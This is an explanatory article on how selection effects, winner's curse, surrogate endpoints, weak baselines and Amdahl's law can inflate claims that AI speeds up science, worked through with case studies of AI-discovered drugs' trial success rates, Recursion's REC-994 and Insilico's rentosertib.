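# Selection effects and weak baselines in claims that AI speeds up science

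## How a true result can give a misleading number

Scientists use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to propose drugs and materials, solve equations, prove theorems and write research software. Claims about how much these systems help usually circulate as one figure, such as a success rate in trials, a count of new crystals, a speed-up factor or a tally of solved problems. People keep repeating this headline number after they have forgotten how it was obtained, and some base forecasts on it.

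A headline number can be accurate and still mislead. Suppose a software company announces that its AI made research four times faster, and a team of chemists really did finish a job in a quarter of the usual time. A careful reader would still ask which results the company picked, what it measured, what it compared the chemists with, and whether it left out teams that tried the AI and got nothing from it.

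### Picked results and missing failures

A selection effect is a distortion that arises because the cases people see are not a fair sample of all cases. In finance, for example, analysts usually test a trading strategy on old prices before selling it. This is called a backtest, and a computer can run thousands of versions. The best version will look good on those prices whether or not it has any merit. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues note in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* that analysts rarely report how many versions they tried, so investors cannot judge the best one. With only two years of daily prices to test on, an analyst should try no more than seven versions.

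The sales pitch leaves out the total number of attempts anyone made, including those that failed or went unreported. A reader who knows that number can make some allowance for luck. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) does this for the Sharpe ratio, a common measure of return relative to risk, by marking a strategy down further the more trials were run to find it.

Survivorship bias is the selection effect that occurs when failures disappear from the record. A list of today's mutual funds leaves out those that managers closed or merged into others because they did badly, so the average on the list overstates the industry's returns. For American funds, the overstatement has been about 0.9 percentage points a year. The chemists might be survivors in this sense. If the company gave its AI to twenty teams and eight dropped it within a month, an average over the remaining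 twelve is a poor guide for the next customer.

### The best of twenty

The best-looking result among many noisy ones tends to overstate the true size of the effect, even when every measurement was made honestly. This is called the winner's curse. For example, when several companies bid on the same oil field, the highest bid tends to come from a company that overestimated the field's value.

Suppose researchers test twenty methods for speeding up a laboratory task, once each, and none has any real advantage over the usual method. The test is fair but noisy, and its independent errors follow a bell curve, so about two thirds of the readings fall within one standard deviation of the true value, zero. The twenty readings together average out near zero, but the highest is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above it. If one standard deviation is worth ten percentage points of speed and only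 the highest reading is reported, the published result will be, on average, about "19% faster" for a method with no real advantage. In about 40% of such cases, the highest reading also exceeds 1.96 standard deviations, the usual threshold for calling a result statistically significant.

The overstatement grows slowly with the number of methods. It is 1.54 standard deviations for the best of ten and 2.51 for the best of a hundred, according to the exact values in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a collection of computer routines for this problem. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that anyone who ranks options by their estimated value and takes the top one should expect disappointment, even if each estimate is unbiased. In their example, which the explainer *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are all worth exactly zero, but the highest of the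 three estimates is 0.85 on average.

A single study can also suffer from the winner's curse if people hear of it only when its result is striking. In *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, van Zwet and Cator (2020) proved that such selection always leads to overstatement on average, and that the overstatement grows as the noise increases relative to the true effect. By their formula, when the true effect equals one standard error (the typical size of the study's random error), results that pass the usual significance test average about two and a half times the true effect. When the true effect is three standard errors, they overstate it by about 9% on average. The winner's curse is therefore a good reason to distrust small studies with dramatic results, but not to dismiss a large, well-measured effect.

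Van Zwet and Cator plotted more than a million z-values (an effect divided by its standard error) from medical papers published between 1976 and 2019. Strikingly few lay between −2 and 2, where results are not statistically significant. They then gathered 732 z-values from a stage of analysis before researchers had selected any results, and small values were the most common. So small values probably occur but are left out of published papers. To correct for this, Van Zwet and Cator recommend shrinkage, which moves a noisy estimate toward what one expected beforehand.

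### What the study measured

An endpoint is the outcome that a study measures to decide whether it succeeded. Researchers often cannot wait for the outcome they care about, so they measure something quicker. Medical researchers call this a surrogate endpoint. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016) defines it as an endpoint that substitutes for measuring how a patient feels, functions or survives, and that researchers expect to predict the real benefit.

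A drug can suppress a warning sign and still raise the risk of death. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign, so drugs that suppress them seem likely to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this in 1,498 patients, about half of whom received one of two such drugs. The investigators stopped the trial early, after ten months on average, because the risk of death on the drugs was 2.5 times the risk on placebo. The review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, which gives these figures, also warns doctors against applying the result to heart patients unlike those in the trial.

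A smaller trial, one of the examples in *Outcome based subgroup analysis*, combined a misleading endpoint with survivorship bias. Cowley and colleagues gave the drug lorcainide to 48 patients with suspected heart attacks and a placebo to 47. In the sixth week they found severe irregular heartbeats in 2 of the 24 lorcainide patients whose hearts they could still record, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. They concluded that lorcainide was an effective drug against irregular heartbeats. By then, nine lorcainide patients and one placebo patient had died. They noted that they had not designed the trial to evaluate survival, but the patients who died were also missing from the comparison of heartbeats.

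The endpoint the company measured also matters. Perhaps the chemists finished a literature search in a quarter of the time. That doesn't show that they discovered anything sooner, and the company may never have checked.

### Compared with what

A baseline is what a study compares its result with. If people who take a new cold remedy recover in a week, the remedy has achieved nothing unless people without it take longer.

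A weak baseline is a comparison that performs worse than the best available alternative. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for people who plan randomised trials, explains that a new drug will seem more effective than it is if the comparison group gets too low a dose of the established drug. Too high a dose causes side effects in the comparison group, which make the new drug's own harms look mild. In two samples of trial protocols from 2016, 24% and 17% did not explain the choice of comparison.

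A shifting baseline is a comparison that changes between reports of a claim, or that someone chooses after seeing the result. Climate pledges show how much the choice of baseline can matter. In April 2021 the European Union aimed to cut its emissions to 55% below their 1990 level by 2030, while the United States announced a cut of 50% to 52% from its 2005 level. *How come nations' climate targets don't compare?* (Borenstein, 2021) includes analysts' conversions of both goals to the same starting years.

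| Cut by 2030, counted from | 1990 | 2005 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| United States (minimum pledge) | 41% | 50% | about 40% |

How the European and American emissions goals compare depends on the base year. The European goal is far more ambitious when counted from 1990, the two are about level when counted from 2005, and the American goal is ahead when counted from 2019. Governments choose their own base years, and Borenstein reports that they tend to choose a year when their emissions were at or near their peak.

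The meaning of "four times faster" depends on the comparison. It might mean four times faster than chemists who work by hand. If most chemists already use a program that doubles their speed, the AI is only twice as fast as the program it would replace.

### From one task to the whole project

Suppose the company's claim passes every test so far, meaning that the gain is typical of all the teams, the endpoint is sensible and the baseline is strong. The factor of four still applies only to the part of the work that the AI was used for. The bottleneck formula converts a gain on part of the work into a gain on all of it.

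Set the time that a project used to take at 1. Let p be the share of that time that went on work the AI can speed up, and let s be the number of times faster that work becomes. The rest of the project, 1 − p, takes as long as it did before. The accelerated part used to take p and now takes p/s. The new total is therefore (1 − p) + p/s, and the overall speed-up is the old time divided by the new time:

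overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who presented the argument in 1967.

If the chemists used to spend 40% of their time on tasks that the AI makes four times faster, p is 0.4 and s is 4. The untouched work still takes 0.6 of the old time and the accelerated work now takes 0.1, for a total of 0.7 and an overall speed-up of about 1.43. Even if the AI did its share of the work instantly, the project would still take 0.6 of the old time, an overall speed-up of 1.67. For the whole project to go four times faster, an instantaneous AI would have to do 75% of the original work.

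The share p in the formula must be the share of time the accelerated tasks took before the AI arrived. Afterwards, they take only 0.1 out of 0.7, or 14%, of the chemists' time. Someone who surveys the chemists then and puts 14% into the formula will get a speedup of 1.12 instead of 1.43.

It also assumes that people do the same work as before, only faster, but people often do more of a task when it becomes quicker. If the chemists still spent 40% of their week on the accelerated tasks, they would finish four times as many of those tasks and the same amount of everything else. How much this speeds up research depends on how useful the extra tasks are. A hundred more simulations help a great deal if a lack of simulations was holding up the project, but much less if the laboratory can test only five compounds a month.

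### Useful, better, faster

"Our AI made research four times faster" runs together three claims that need different evidence.

The most modest claim is that AI did something useful. One good example can establish it, and the denominator hardly matters, since a catalyst that works is a catalyst that works however many others failed. (The denominator does matter to anyone who wants to know what the next catalyst will cost.)

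Saying that AI did the job better than the alternative is a stronger claim than saying that it did the job. Supporting it requires comparing AI with the best other method, given similar time and money, and counting the failures of both.

The strongest claim is that the whole field now moves faster. Supporting it requires knowing how much of the field's work the AI speeds up, how many researchers use it, and which steps remain slow. An outcome measured across the field, such as the time from a first idea to a product in use, would be even better evidence.

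None of these claims implies the next. An AI can find a useful catalyst that an older program would have found for less money. It can also beat every older program at proposing catalysts while factories still take ten years to adopt one.

The same errors can hide real progress, so a low number needs as much scrutiny as a high one. Small studies often miss real effects and inflate the ones they report. The *Scientific Opinion of the PPR Panel on the follow‐up of the findings*, a review of research on pesticides and health, describes both faults. If people in the comparison group quietly use AI, the measured gain shrinks toward zero. Measuring only the hours saved leaves out experiments that nobody would have attempted before. A company may keep its best results secret, which is a selection effect in the opposite direction. A slow, careful study may describe a tool that its users have since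 replaced.

Someone who forecasts automated AI R&D, meaning AI systems that do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems, needs the claim about the whole field to estimate how soon better systems will arrive and whether each generation will bring the next one sooner. A useful result, or even a fair win over the older method, is not enough to answer those questions. An AI that writes code four times faster brings the next system forward only to the extent that writing code was holding it up, and researchers may still have to wait for their experiments to run. If an advance would take ten years at the old pace, a forecaster who uses the company's figure of four as the speed-up will expect it in two and a half years, whereas a speed-up of 1.43 means it takes seven.

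## The success rate of AI-discovered drugs in early trials

Before selling a new drug, a company usually has to test it in people in three phases. Phase I mainly tests safety and dose, Phase II looks for signs of benefit, and Phase III measures the benefit in large groups. Most drugs fail in one of these phases, so a method that produced better candidates would be very valuable.

The best-known evidence that AI is such a method comes from the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues at BCG reported that 80% to 90% of drugs discovered with AI succeeded in Phase I, compared with 40% to 65% for the industry in the past. Two years later, Shroff (2026) was still citing the figure in *Artificial intelligence designed drugs Hit 90% Phase I success rate in trials*, and described it as nearly double the historical average.

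The counts behind the percentages are small. Lopes, Coletti and colleagues (2025) report in *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* that 21 of 24 molecules passed Phase I and 4 of 10 passed Phase II. The Phase II rate was about the same as the industry average of roughly 40% that BCG quoted. Most of the drugs had not progressed that far. Singhera, Overhulse and colleagues (2026) report in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* that 67 of the 75 drugs that had entered trials since 2015 were still in trials in 2023.

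### How much 24 and 10 can tell

If the same companies tested another 24 molecules, they would probably not get exactly 21 successes again. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying success rates reasonably compatible with a count. By Wilson's method, which works well for small samples, the interval is 69% to 96% for 21 successes out of 24, and 17% to 69% for 4 out of 10.

The whole Phase I interval is above 65%, the top of BCG's range for the industry. If the 24 molecules were a fair sample, luck would be a poor explanation for the gap. But the interval is consistent with both a modest improvement, from 65% to 70%, and a very large one.

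The Phase II interval includes a wide range of success rates. If each drug had a 29% chance of passing, which is close to one common estimate for the industry, ten drugs would still produce four or more successes about a third of the time. Ten drugs are too few to reveal a difference unless it is very large, so these results don't support the conclusion in many summaries that AI makes no difference in Phase II.

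### Which historical rate?

Analysts' estimates of the industry's success rates differ widely. The first three rows of the table below come from studies reviewed in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* by Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025). The fourth row shows success rates calculated from failure rates given by Singhera and colleagues.

| Drugs studied | Passed Phase I | Passed Phase II | From Phase I to approval |
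|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer drugs of the 20 largest companies, 1990–2005 | 76.8% | 59.4% | 26.1% |
| Drugs of 835 companies, 2003–2011 | 64% | 32% | 10.4% |
| Drugs of 1,779 companies, 2011–2020 | 52.0% | 28.9% | 7.9% |
| Cancer drugs, 2017–2025 | 35.3% | 20.8% | 4.1% |
| BCG's AI-discovered drugs, to 2023 | 87.5% | 40% | none yet |

The AI drugs had a higher Phase I success rate than the drugs in any other row, although the interval around their rate includes the 76.8% in the top row. Schuhmacher and colleagues call the overall rate in that study exceptionally high and note that later studies did not confirm it. In Phase II, four out of ten AI drugs succeeded, which is better than in three of the other rows but worse than in the fourth. None of those four rows is close to the 40% that BCG gave as the industry average.

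Whether AI drugs appear to outperform the industry depends on the baseline. PitchBook, a firm that sells data on private companies, used the same success rates for AI drugs as BCG in a year-end report, which BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* describes. PitchBook compared the 40% in Phase II with an industry average of 29%. In BCG's comparison, the same 40% had only matched the industry, so the 11-percentage-point advantage came from the change in baseline. PitchBook also projected that a drug's overall chance of success might rise from about 8% to 18%, but noted that AI-focused companies had completed only ten trials.

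The rates also depend on what analysts count. Most studies calculate the share of drug programmes that move from each phase to the next and multiply these shares together. Schuhmacher and colleagues instead compared the number of drugs that entered trials at 18 large companies between 2006 and 2022 with the number that won a first approval. The companies' success rates averaged 14.3%, ranging from 8% at AbbVie to 23% at Amgen. A drug can fail against one disease and win approval for another, so counting drugs tends to give a higher rate than counting each combination of drug and disease. The 14.3% average also gives every company equal weight, whereas dividing all 274 approvals by all 2,092 drugs gives 13.1%.

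A fairer baseline would at least match the AI drugs by disease. AI companies' pipelines lean heavily towards cancer, according to *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, and cancer drugs succeed less often than average. Matching by disease would therefore probably make the AI drugs look better.

Matching AI drugs with other drugs by trial design could make the AI drugs look better or worse. Some trials admit only patients with a particular biomarker, a measurable trait that suggests the drug should work for them. Singhera and colleagues cite an analysis of trials from 2011 to 2020 in which the Phase II success rate was 46% with such selection and 28% without it. That difference is bigger than the one PitchBook reported between AI drugs and the industry, so a few more biomarker trials in one group than in the other could distort the comparison.

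### What counts as an AI drug, and as a success

Lopes and colleagues describe BCG's cohort as including new molecules, vaccines, repurposed drugs (existing drugs tried against a new disease) and drugs aimed at AI-discovered targets (the molecules in the body, usually proteins, that drugs act on). A repurposed drug has typically been through safety tests before, so it should be more likely to pass Phase I.

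The mixture probably doesn't explain the whole result. If six of the 21 successes had been repurposed drugs, the remaining drugs would still have passed at a rate of 15 in 18, or 83%. But the interval would extend down to 61%, so it would no longer be clearly separate from the industry's range.

People also disagree about which drugs count as AI-discovered. Some companies use AI to propose both the target and the molecule, while others use it for one step of an otherwise ordinary project. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey by an AI consultancy, cites a tracker's count of about two dozen AI-designed programmes in trials in late 2023. BCG's figure for that year was 67.

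A newer count shows how much the definition matters. *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, an abstract by Haque, Sai-Palm and colleagues for the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology, reports an industry-wide count. According to IntuitionLabs, it found that 63 companies had put 117 AI-enabled drugs into trials by 1 December 2025, of which 60 had completed Phase I and eight had completed Phase II. BCG had already found ten with Phase II results two years earlier. The total number of drugs that have completed Phase II can't fall over time, so the two teams must have counted different drugs.

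In the newer figures, 60 of 117 drugs (51%) had completed Phase I, whatever the result. That share is close to the industry's average Phase I success rate, but it doesn't measure success, and many of the other 57 drugs may simply have needed more time.

The success rate also depends on what counts as success, because a company may drop a drug that a trial found safe. Many people regard DSP-1181, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, as the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials. Niazi (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, notes that its development stopped after Phase I despite a favourable safety profile. DSP-1181 would therefore count as a success if success means being found safe, but as a failure if it means going on to Phase II.

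Historical success rates generally count the drugs that advanced to the next phase, so they partly reflect company strategy. Schuhmacher and colleagues describe large companies, including Pfizer and Bristol Myers Squibb, that test many compounds early and probably take only their priorities into late trials. Every drug they shelve lowers the historical rate, even if little was wrong with it. A start-up with two drugs and impatient investors has a strong incentive to continue, so it could have a higher Phase I success rate than Pfizer without having better molecules.

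Companies also influence which results outsiders see. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework* notes that a substantial share of BCG's outcome data came from company disclosures rather than independent registries. Stańczak and Niazi (2026) write in *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* that disclosure is voluntary and favours successful results.

A few missing failures would matter. With two more, the count would be 21 out of 26, and the lower end of the interval would be 62%, inside the industry range that BCG quoted. With nine more, the success rate itself would drop below 65%. This can happen without anyone hiding failures, because a disappointing drug that stays in Phase I while its owner looks for a partner isn't counted.

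However, many failures do become public. IntuitionLabs lists at least eight discontinued programmes, including Schrödinger's cancer drug SGR-2921, which the company stopped developing in 2025 after two patients died from the treatment in a Phase I trial. The direction of the disclosure bias is fairly clear, but nobody has measured its size.

### Better molecules or easier targets?

Jayatunga and colleagues found that AI-discovered drugs had a high success rate in Phase I and an ordinary one in Phase II. They attributed this to AI being good at designing molecules that the body absorbs and tolerates, which are the main qualities Phase I tests for. Phase II tests whether acting on the drug's target helps the patient, so a well-designed molecule will still fail there if it is aimed at the wrong target.

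Stańczak and Niazi find this the most natural interpretation but don't think the data establish it. They mention a rival explanation, that AI companies have tended to pursue well-validated targets. Singhera and colleagues cite a similar objection from Bender and colleagues, who note that most AI programmes work on established biology, with chemistry less likely to cause safety or tolerability problems. If earlier drugs have acted on a target without harming people, the next drug aimed at it has an advantage that doesn't come from how it was designed.

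Known targets should also help in Phase II, perhaps even more. Aliper and colleagues built a model called inClinico to predict which drugs would advance from Phase II to Phase III. Singhera and colleagues report that the model's most useful input was information about the target, which scored 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Information about the trial's design scored 0.58.

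If AI companies choose safer targets, and drugs for safer targets are more likely to succeed in Phase II, their drugs should beat the industry average there. Merely matching it would count slightly against the more optimistic reading, but ten drugs are too few to show whether AI drugs did match it.

A direct test would compare AI-designed molecules with conventional ones aimed at the same targets. If the AI molecules still did better in Phase I, their design would be the likely reason. BCG's comparison with the industry as a whole can't separate the effect of design from the effect of target choice.

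### Against companies of the same size

The IQVIA Institute, the research arm of a company that runs clinical trials and sells health data, made a better comparison in 2026. Roland (2026) summarises it in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*. The analysts compared AI-enabled programmes at emerging biopharma companies, the industry's smaller firms, with programmes that did not use AI at companies of the same type and size. They also verified that each programme in the AI group had used AI.

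Over the latest three-year window, 75% of the AI-enabled programmes succeeded in Phase I. Roland calls this a substantial advantage over the comparable programmes. In Phase II the two groups had similar success rates, and too few programmes had Phase III results to analyse.

Matching companies by size addresses much of the concern about comparing start-ups with Pfizer, and vetting the programmes addresses some of the concern about labels. The advantage remains after both steps, which is probably the best evidence so far that there is a real difference in Phase I. The 75% is lower than BCG's 87.5%, as might be expected if some luck or selective reporting had raised the earlier figure, but the two are statistically compatible because 75% lies well inside BCG's interval.

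The comparison does not settle the argument about targets, because the two groups could be similar in size but still differ in how untested their biology was. Roland says that the largest share of the programmes used AI to design a molecule, typically against a known target.

The size of the advantage is also hard to judge. Roland doesn't give the other companies' Phase I rate, and he describes the number of AI programmes only as relatively small. If there were 40, the 95% confidence interval around 75% would run from 60% to 86%, and a rate of 65% for the other companies would fall inside it. The public summary of the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) lists higher success rates among AI-driven programmes as a key finding, but it also omits the comparison rate and the number of programmes.

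Industry-wide success rates did not change from the previous year, and development times grew to match the longest of the past decade. These figures rule out any claim that AI is already transforming drug development as a whole, but they are weak evidence about whether AI-discovered drugs are better. If such drugs made up 3% of those entering trials and passed Phase I at 75% instead of 52%, the industry's Phase I success rate would rise by only 0.7 percentage points.

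### What a better Phase I rate is worth

If the Phase I advantage is real, its effect on the number of approved drugs depends on how the extra drugs that pass Phase I do in later trials.

At the success rates for 2011 to 2020, 52 of every 100 drugs pass Phase I, and 28.9% of those pass Phase II. Companies then seek approval for 57.8% of the drugs that enter Phase III, and regulators approve 90.6% of the applications, which results in 7.9 approvals. The other rows of the table below raise the Phase I rate to BCG's 87.5% and vary the later rates.

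| Of 100 drugs entering trials | Pass Phase I | Pass Phase II | Pass Phase III | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates for 2011–2020 | 52 | 15 | 8.7 | 7.9 |
| Phase I improves, later rates hold | 87.5 | 25 | 14.6 | 13.2 |
| Phase I improves, extra drugs fail in Phase II | 87.5 | 15 | 8.7 | 7.9 |
| Phase I improves, extra drugs fail in Phase III | 87.5 | 25 | 8.7 | 7.9 |
| Phase I improves, Phase II rises to 40% | 87.5 | 35 | 20.2 | 18.3 |

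If success rates in later phases hold, approvals rise by 68%. An unchanged Phase II rate would then be rather good news, though commentators often present it as a let-down, because it would mean that the additional drugs getting through Phase I were as likely to work as the rest. Roland argues of the IQVIA comparison that the Phase II rate should have fallen if AI had merely pushed weak drugs through Phase I.

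For approvals to stay at 7.9, the Phase II success rate would have to fall to about 17.2%, with only 15 of the 87.5 drugs passing. BCG's interval for Phase II, based on ten drugs, starts at 16.8%, so it narrowly fails to rule out that rate. But if the true rate were 17.2%, the probability of four or more successes among the ten would be only about 8%. IQVIA's finding of comparable Phase II rates is further evidence against such a fall, though its strength depends on the missing cohort size.

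The extra failures could also come in Phase III. The Phase II success rate would look healthy, but 25 drugs instead of 15 would enter Phase III, and the ten additional drugs would all fail there. Companies would spend more on trials, and patients would get no more medicines than before. There is not yet enough Phase III evidence to rule this out. A Phase III trial of rentosertib, one of the most advanced AI-designed drugs, was registered only in July 2026, and IntuitionLabs found no approved AI-discovered drug as of that month.

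*Digital Alchemy*, a 2025 review, concludes directly from the Phase I figures that new drugs will have better odds of success and reach patients faster. The odds improve only if success rates in later phases hold up, and a higher pass rate does not by itself shorten any trial. *Artificial intelligence and anti-cancer drugs* is more cautious and notes that there is little independent evidence that AI raises the success rate from first trials to approval in oncology.

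The last row of the table gives about 18%, the figure PitchBook projected. Higher Phase I success accounts for the rise from 7.9% to 13.2%. The other five percentage points depend on Phase II success being 40% rather than 29%, and the evidence for that is four successes among ten drugs, about one more than the industry average would predict.

Safer molecules alone can raise the approval rate only so far, much as the bottleneck formula limits the gain from speeding up one part of a project. If every drug passed Phase I and nothing else changed, 100 drugs would yield 15.1 approvals. Doubling only the Phase II rate would yield 15.7. An AI that doubled the Phase II rate by reliably identifying which targets matter in a disease would therefore lead to slightly more approvals than one that never designed an unsafe molecule.

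It will take some time to find out whether AI helps in Phase II. Analysts would need results from about 140 AI-discovered drugs that had finished Phase II to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true success rate of 40% from the 28.9% average. Haque and colleagues counted eight such drugs as of the end of 2025.

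## Single drug candidates presented as proof

Few AI-discovered drugs have finished Phase II, so people often judge whether the approach works by looking at individual drugs. Two of the best known are Recursion's REC-994 and Insilico Medicine's rentosertib. Each met the main goal of a small Phase II trial, and each company presented the result as support for its AI system. Recursion has since abandoned REC-994, while rentosertib is now in Phase III.

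### How REC-994 met its goal

Recursion developed REC-994 for cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease in which clusters of enlarged blood vessels form in the brain and spinal cord. The clusters can cause seizures and strokes, and no drug treats them. The company enrolled 62 patients in a Phase II trial and randomly assigned them to take a placebo, 200 mg of the drug or 400 mg of the drug for 12 months.

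Recursion (2024) announced in September that REC-994 had met its trial's primary endpoint, which was safety and tolerability. Side effects were about as common and as severe with the drug as with the placebo. An inactive pill would also have met this endpoint, so meeting it is not evidence that the drug works.

Safety is a sensible primary endpoint for an early trial, and Recursion said this one was too small to show a statistically significant benefit. But someone who reads only that a Phase II drug "met its primary endpoint" could easily conclude that it worked. The evidence on safety was also limited, because a drug that harms one patient in 20 has a 36% chance of harming nobody in a group of 20.

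The evidence of benefit was thin. Brain scans showed a trend towards smaller lesions at the higher dose, but neither patients nor doctors reported any improvement. Najat Khan, Recursion's head of research and development, still called the result "an early proof-of-platform milestone" for the company's AI system. Investors seem to have been less convinced, as the company's shares opened 10% lower, according to Fierce Biotech's *Recursion's phase 2 brain disease trial yields scant evidence of efficacy*.

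### A trend that disappeared

Recursion (2025) presented the detailed scan results the following February.

| After 12 months | 400 mg | 200 mg | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients compared | 20 | 17 | 18 |
| Share whose lesions shrank | 50% | similar to placebo | 28% |
| Average change in total lesion volume | −457 mm³ | +61 mm³ | +53 mm³ |

The percentages represent ten patients and five patients. If the drug did nothing, a gap at least that wide would appear in about one in five trials of this size. The company's own analysis of the change in lesion volume gave a p-value of 0.449, so a useless drug would produce a difference at least that large in about 45% of such trials. Recursion would have needed about 76 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 50% and 28%.

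Recursion also reported a trend towards better functioning on the modified Rankin scale, which grades disability. However, the patients on 400 mg started more disabled than those on placebo, so they had more room to improve, and people who enter a trial when their symptoms are unusually bad often get better without treatment. Six other scales, completed by patients or doctors, showed no difference between the groups. Recursion looked separately at seizures, bleeding, the deposits around lesions and patients with brainstem lesions. With so many comparisons, a few will probably favour the drug by chance.

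Most of the patients who completed the 12 months then entered an extension study, in which those who had been on the placebo or the lower dose switched to 400 mg. This was a second test of the drug, because if it had shrunk lesions in the original 400 mg group, it should also have shrunk them in the patients who switched from placebo.

In *Statement from Recursion regarding REC-994 Trial*, published by the Alliance to Cure Cavernous Malformation, Recursion told patients that the promising trends in the trial had not lasted in any group, including the former placebo patients, whom it considered the most important. Scans and functioning were about what the company would have expected without treatment, and it ended the programme in spring 2025.

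### Rentosertib and the 98 millilitres

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis scars the lungs, and patients typically live only a few years after diagnosis. The two older drugs for it, nintedanib and pirfenidone, slow the loss of lung capacity but do not reverse it. Insilico used one AI system to choose the protein TNIK as a target and another to design rentosertib, a molecule that blocks it.

The company tested rentosertib on 71 patients in China for 12 weeks. One group took a placebo, and the others took 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. The primary endpoint was again safety, measured by the share of patients who had at least one adverse event. The company also measured forced vital capacity, the most air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. Insilico Medicine (2025) reported that this capacity rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients taking 60 mg once a day and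 fell by 20.3 mL in those on the placebo.

If that difference is real, it is impressive, because lung capacity rarely improves in this disease. But each group had only about 18 patients. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives 95% confidence intervals of 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the top dose and −116.1 to 75.6 mL for the placebo. These imply an interval of roughly −10 to 250 mL for the 119 mL difference between the groups, so the trial is compatible with a very large benefit and, just barely, with no benefit.

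The placebo figure also changed between announcements. In November 2024 the company reported an average fall of 62.3 mL on placebo, according to Fierce Biotech's *Insilico's AI-designed med tied to respiratory health improvements*. The top-dose result was the same in both announcements, so the change in the placebo figure alone reduced the advantage over placebo by about a quarter, from 161 mL to 119 mL. With the earlier figure and the same margin of error, the interval would have excluded zero.

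Insilico did not explain the change in its 2025 announcement, but one chart there leaves out a placebo patient whose lung capacity differed by more than 600 mL between two measurements taken before treatment. If the 2024 average left out one patient and the 2025 average included everyone, that patient must have gained about 650 to 700 mL, which would fit an unreliable starting measurement. There are good arguments both for leaving out such a patient and for including them. Whatever the reason for the change, a single patient can move the average of a group this small by tens of millilitres.

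*ERS Congress 2025*, a summary of research presented to the European Respiratory Society, gives a third figure, 188 mL, for the gain in "the treatment group". No dose group can have averaged that much, since Insilico describes 98.4 mL as the largest average gain. The figure presumably comes from a subgroup of patients, but the summary doesn't say so, and a reader would think the drug was almost twice as effective as the trial found.

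Insilico Medicine's *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug* announced that the company's trial of 71 patients at 21 Chinese sites had met its goals. When the company later released the lung figures in November, BioSpace's *Insilico Aces Second Mid-Stage IPF Trial in a Row* counted them as another success. The details match those of the first announcement, so both reports describe the same trial.

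A second trial, in the United States, began in February 2024 and was listed to finish in February 2026. Insilico had posted no results by late March 2026, according to *NCT05975983*, a page on FDAAA TrialsTracker, which monitors whether companies report trial results on time. The company has until February 2027 to post them. Until it does, the Chinese result can't be compared with the US results, which would be the most obvious check on it.

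### Judging the result against other lung drugs

Lung capacity normally falls in this disease. AJMC (2025) reports a large trial of nerandomilast in which patients on placebo lost about 149 mL over 52 weeks if they took no other drug for the disease, and 192 mL if they also took nintedanib. At those rates, a patient would lose about 34 to 44 mL in 12 weeks. One of Insilico's two placebo figures is below that range and the other is above it.

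Nerandomilast reduced the loss by about 70 mL over the year in both sets of patients. Rentosertib's apparent advantage was 119 mL in less than a quarter of that time. The small trial probably overstated rentosertib's effect, as one would expect from the winner's curse, though it could be a far better drug than the newest one on the market.

Promising early results are also common in this field. *ERS Congress 2025* describes a small trial of another drug, buloxibutid, in which treated patients gained 23 mL over 36 weeks while the comparison group lost 114 mL. This gap is wider than rentosertib's and was measured over a longer period, and the summary does not mention AI.

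Early trial results can reverse. HCPLive's *Pamufetinib Fails to Slow FVC Decline in Progressive Fibrosing ILD* (2026) reports a trial of 243 patients with lung scarring that was worsening despite treatment. Pamufetinib seemed to help for about the first ten weeks, but by week 26, patients on the higher dose had lost 158 mL of forced vital capacity (FVC), compared with 64 mL for those who had only continued their usual drugs. A 12-week trial would have ended soon after the apparent benefit and well before the final result.

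Simon Cruwys, a pharmacologist who was not involved in the rentosertib trial, raised a different concern with Saintsing in *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment*. Some of the patients were already taking nintedanib or pirfenidone, and rentosertib gave them no additional benefit. Cruwys wanted this explained before any larger trial. Both older drugs are about to become cheaper as their patents expire, so a new drug that adds no benefit to them would be hard to sell.

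The reported rise in benefit with dose is some evidence in the drug's favour, since chance alone would put the best result at the top dose only about a third of the time. But Fierce Biotech reports that, on a questionnaire about coughing, only patients who took 60 mg once a day improved meaningfully, even though those who took 30 mg twice a day got the same daily total. Taking the drug all at once may help by producing a higher peak level in the blood, or the difference may be noise.

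The Phase III trial should settle much of this. Insilico Medicine plans to enrol 320 patients and treat them for 52 weeks (Insilico Medicine, 2026), and it announced in September that the first had received a dose (Insilico Medicine, 2026). According to Respiratory Therapy, the primary endpoint is the yearly rate of decline in forced vital capacity, so this time the drug must preserve patients' lung capacity better than a placebo to meet its goal.

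### How much one drug can tell

*A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* treats rentosertib's progress into clinical trials as validation of the AI methods behind it, without waiting for Phase III. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, are more careful and say the drug's promise depends on confirmation that it works.

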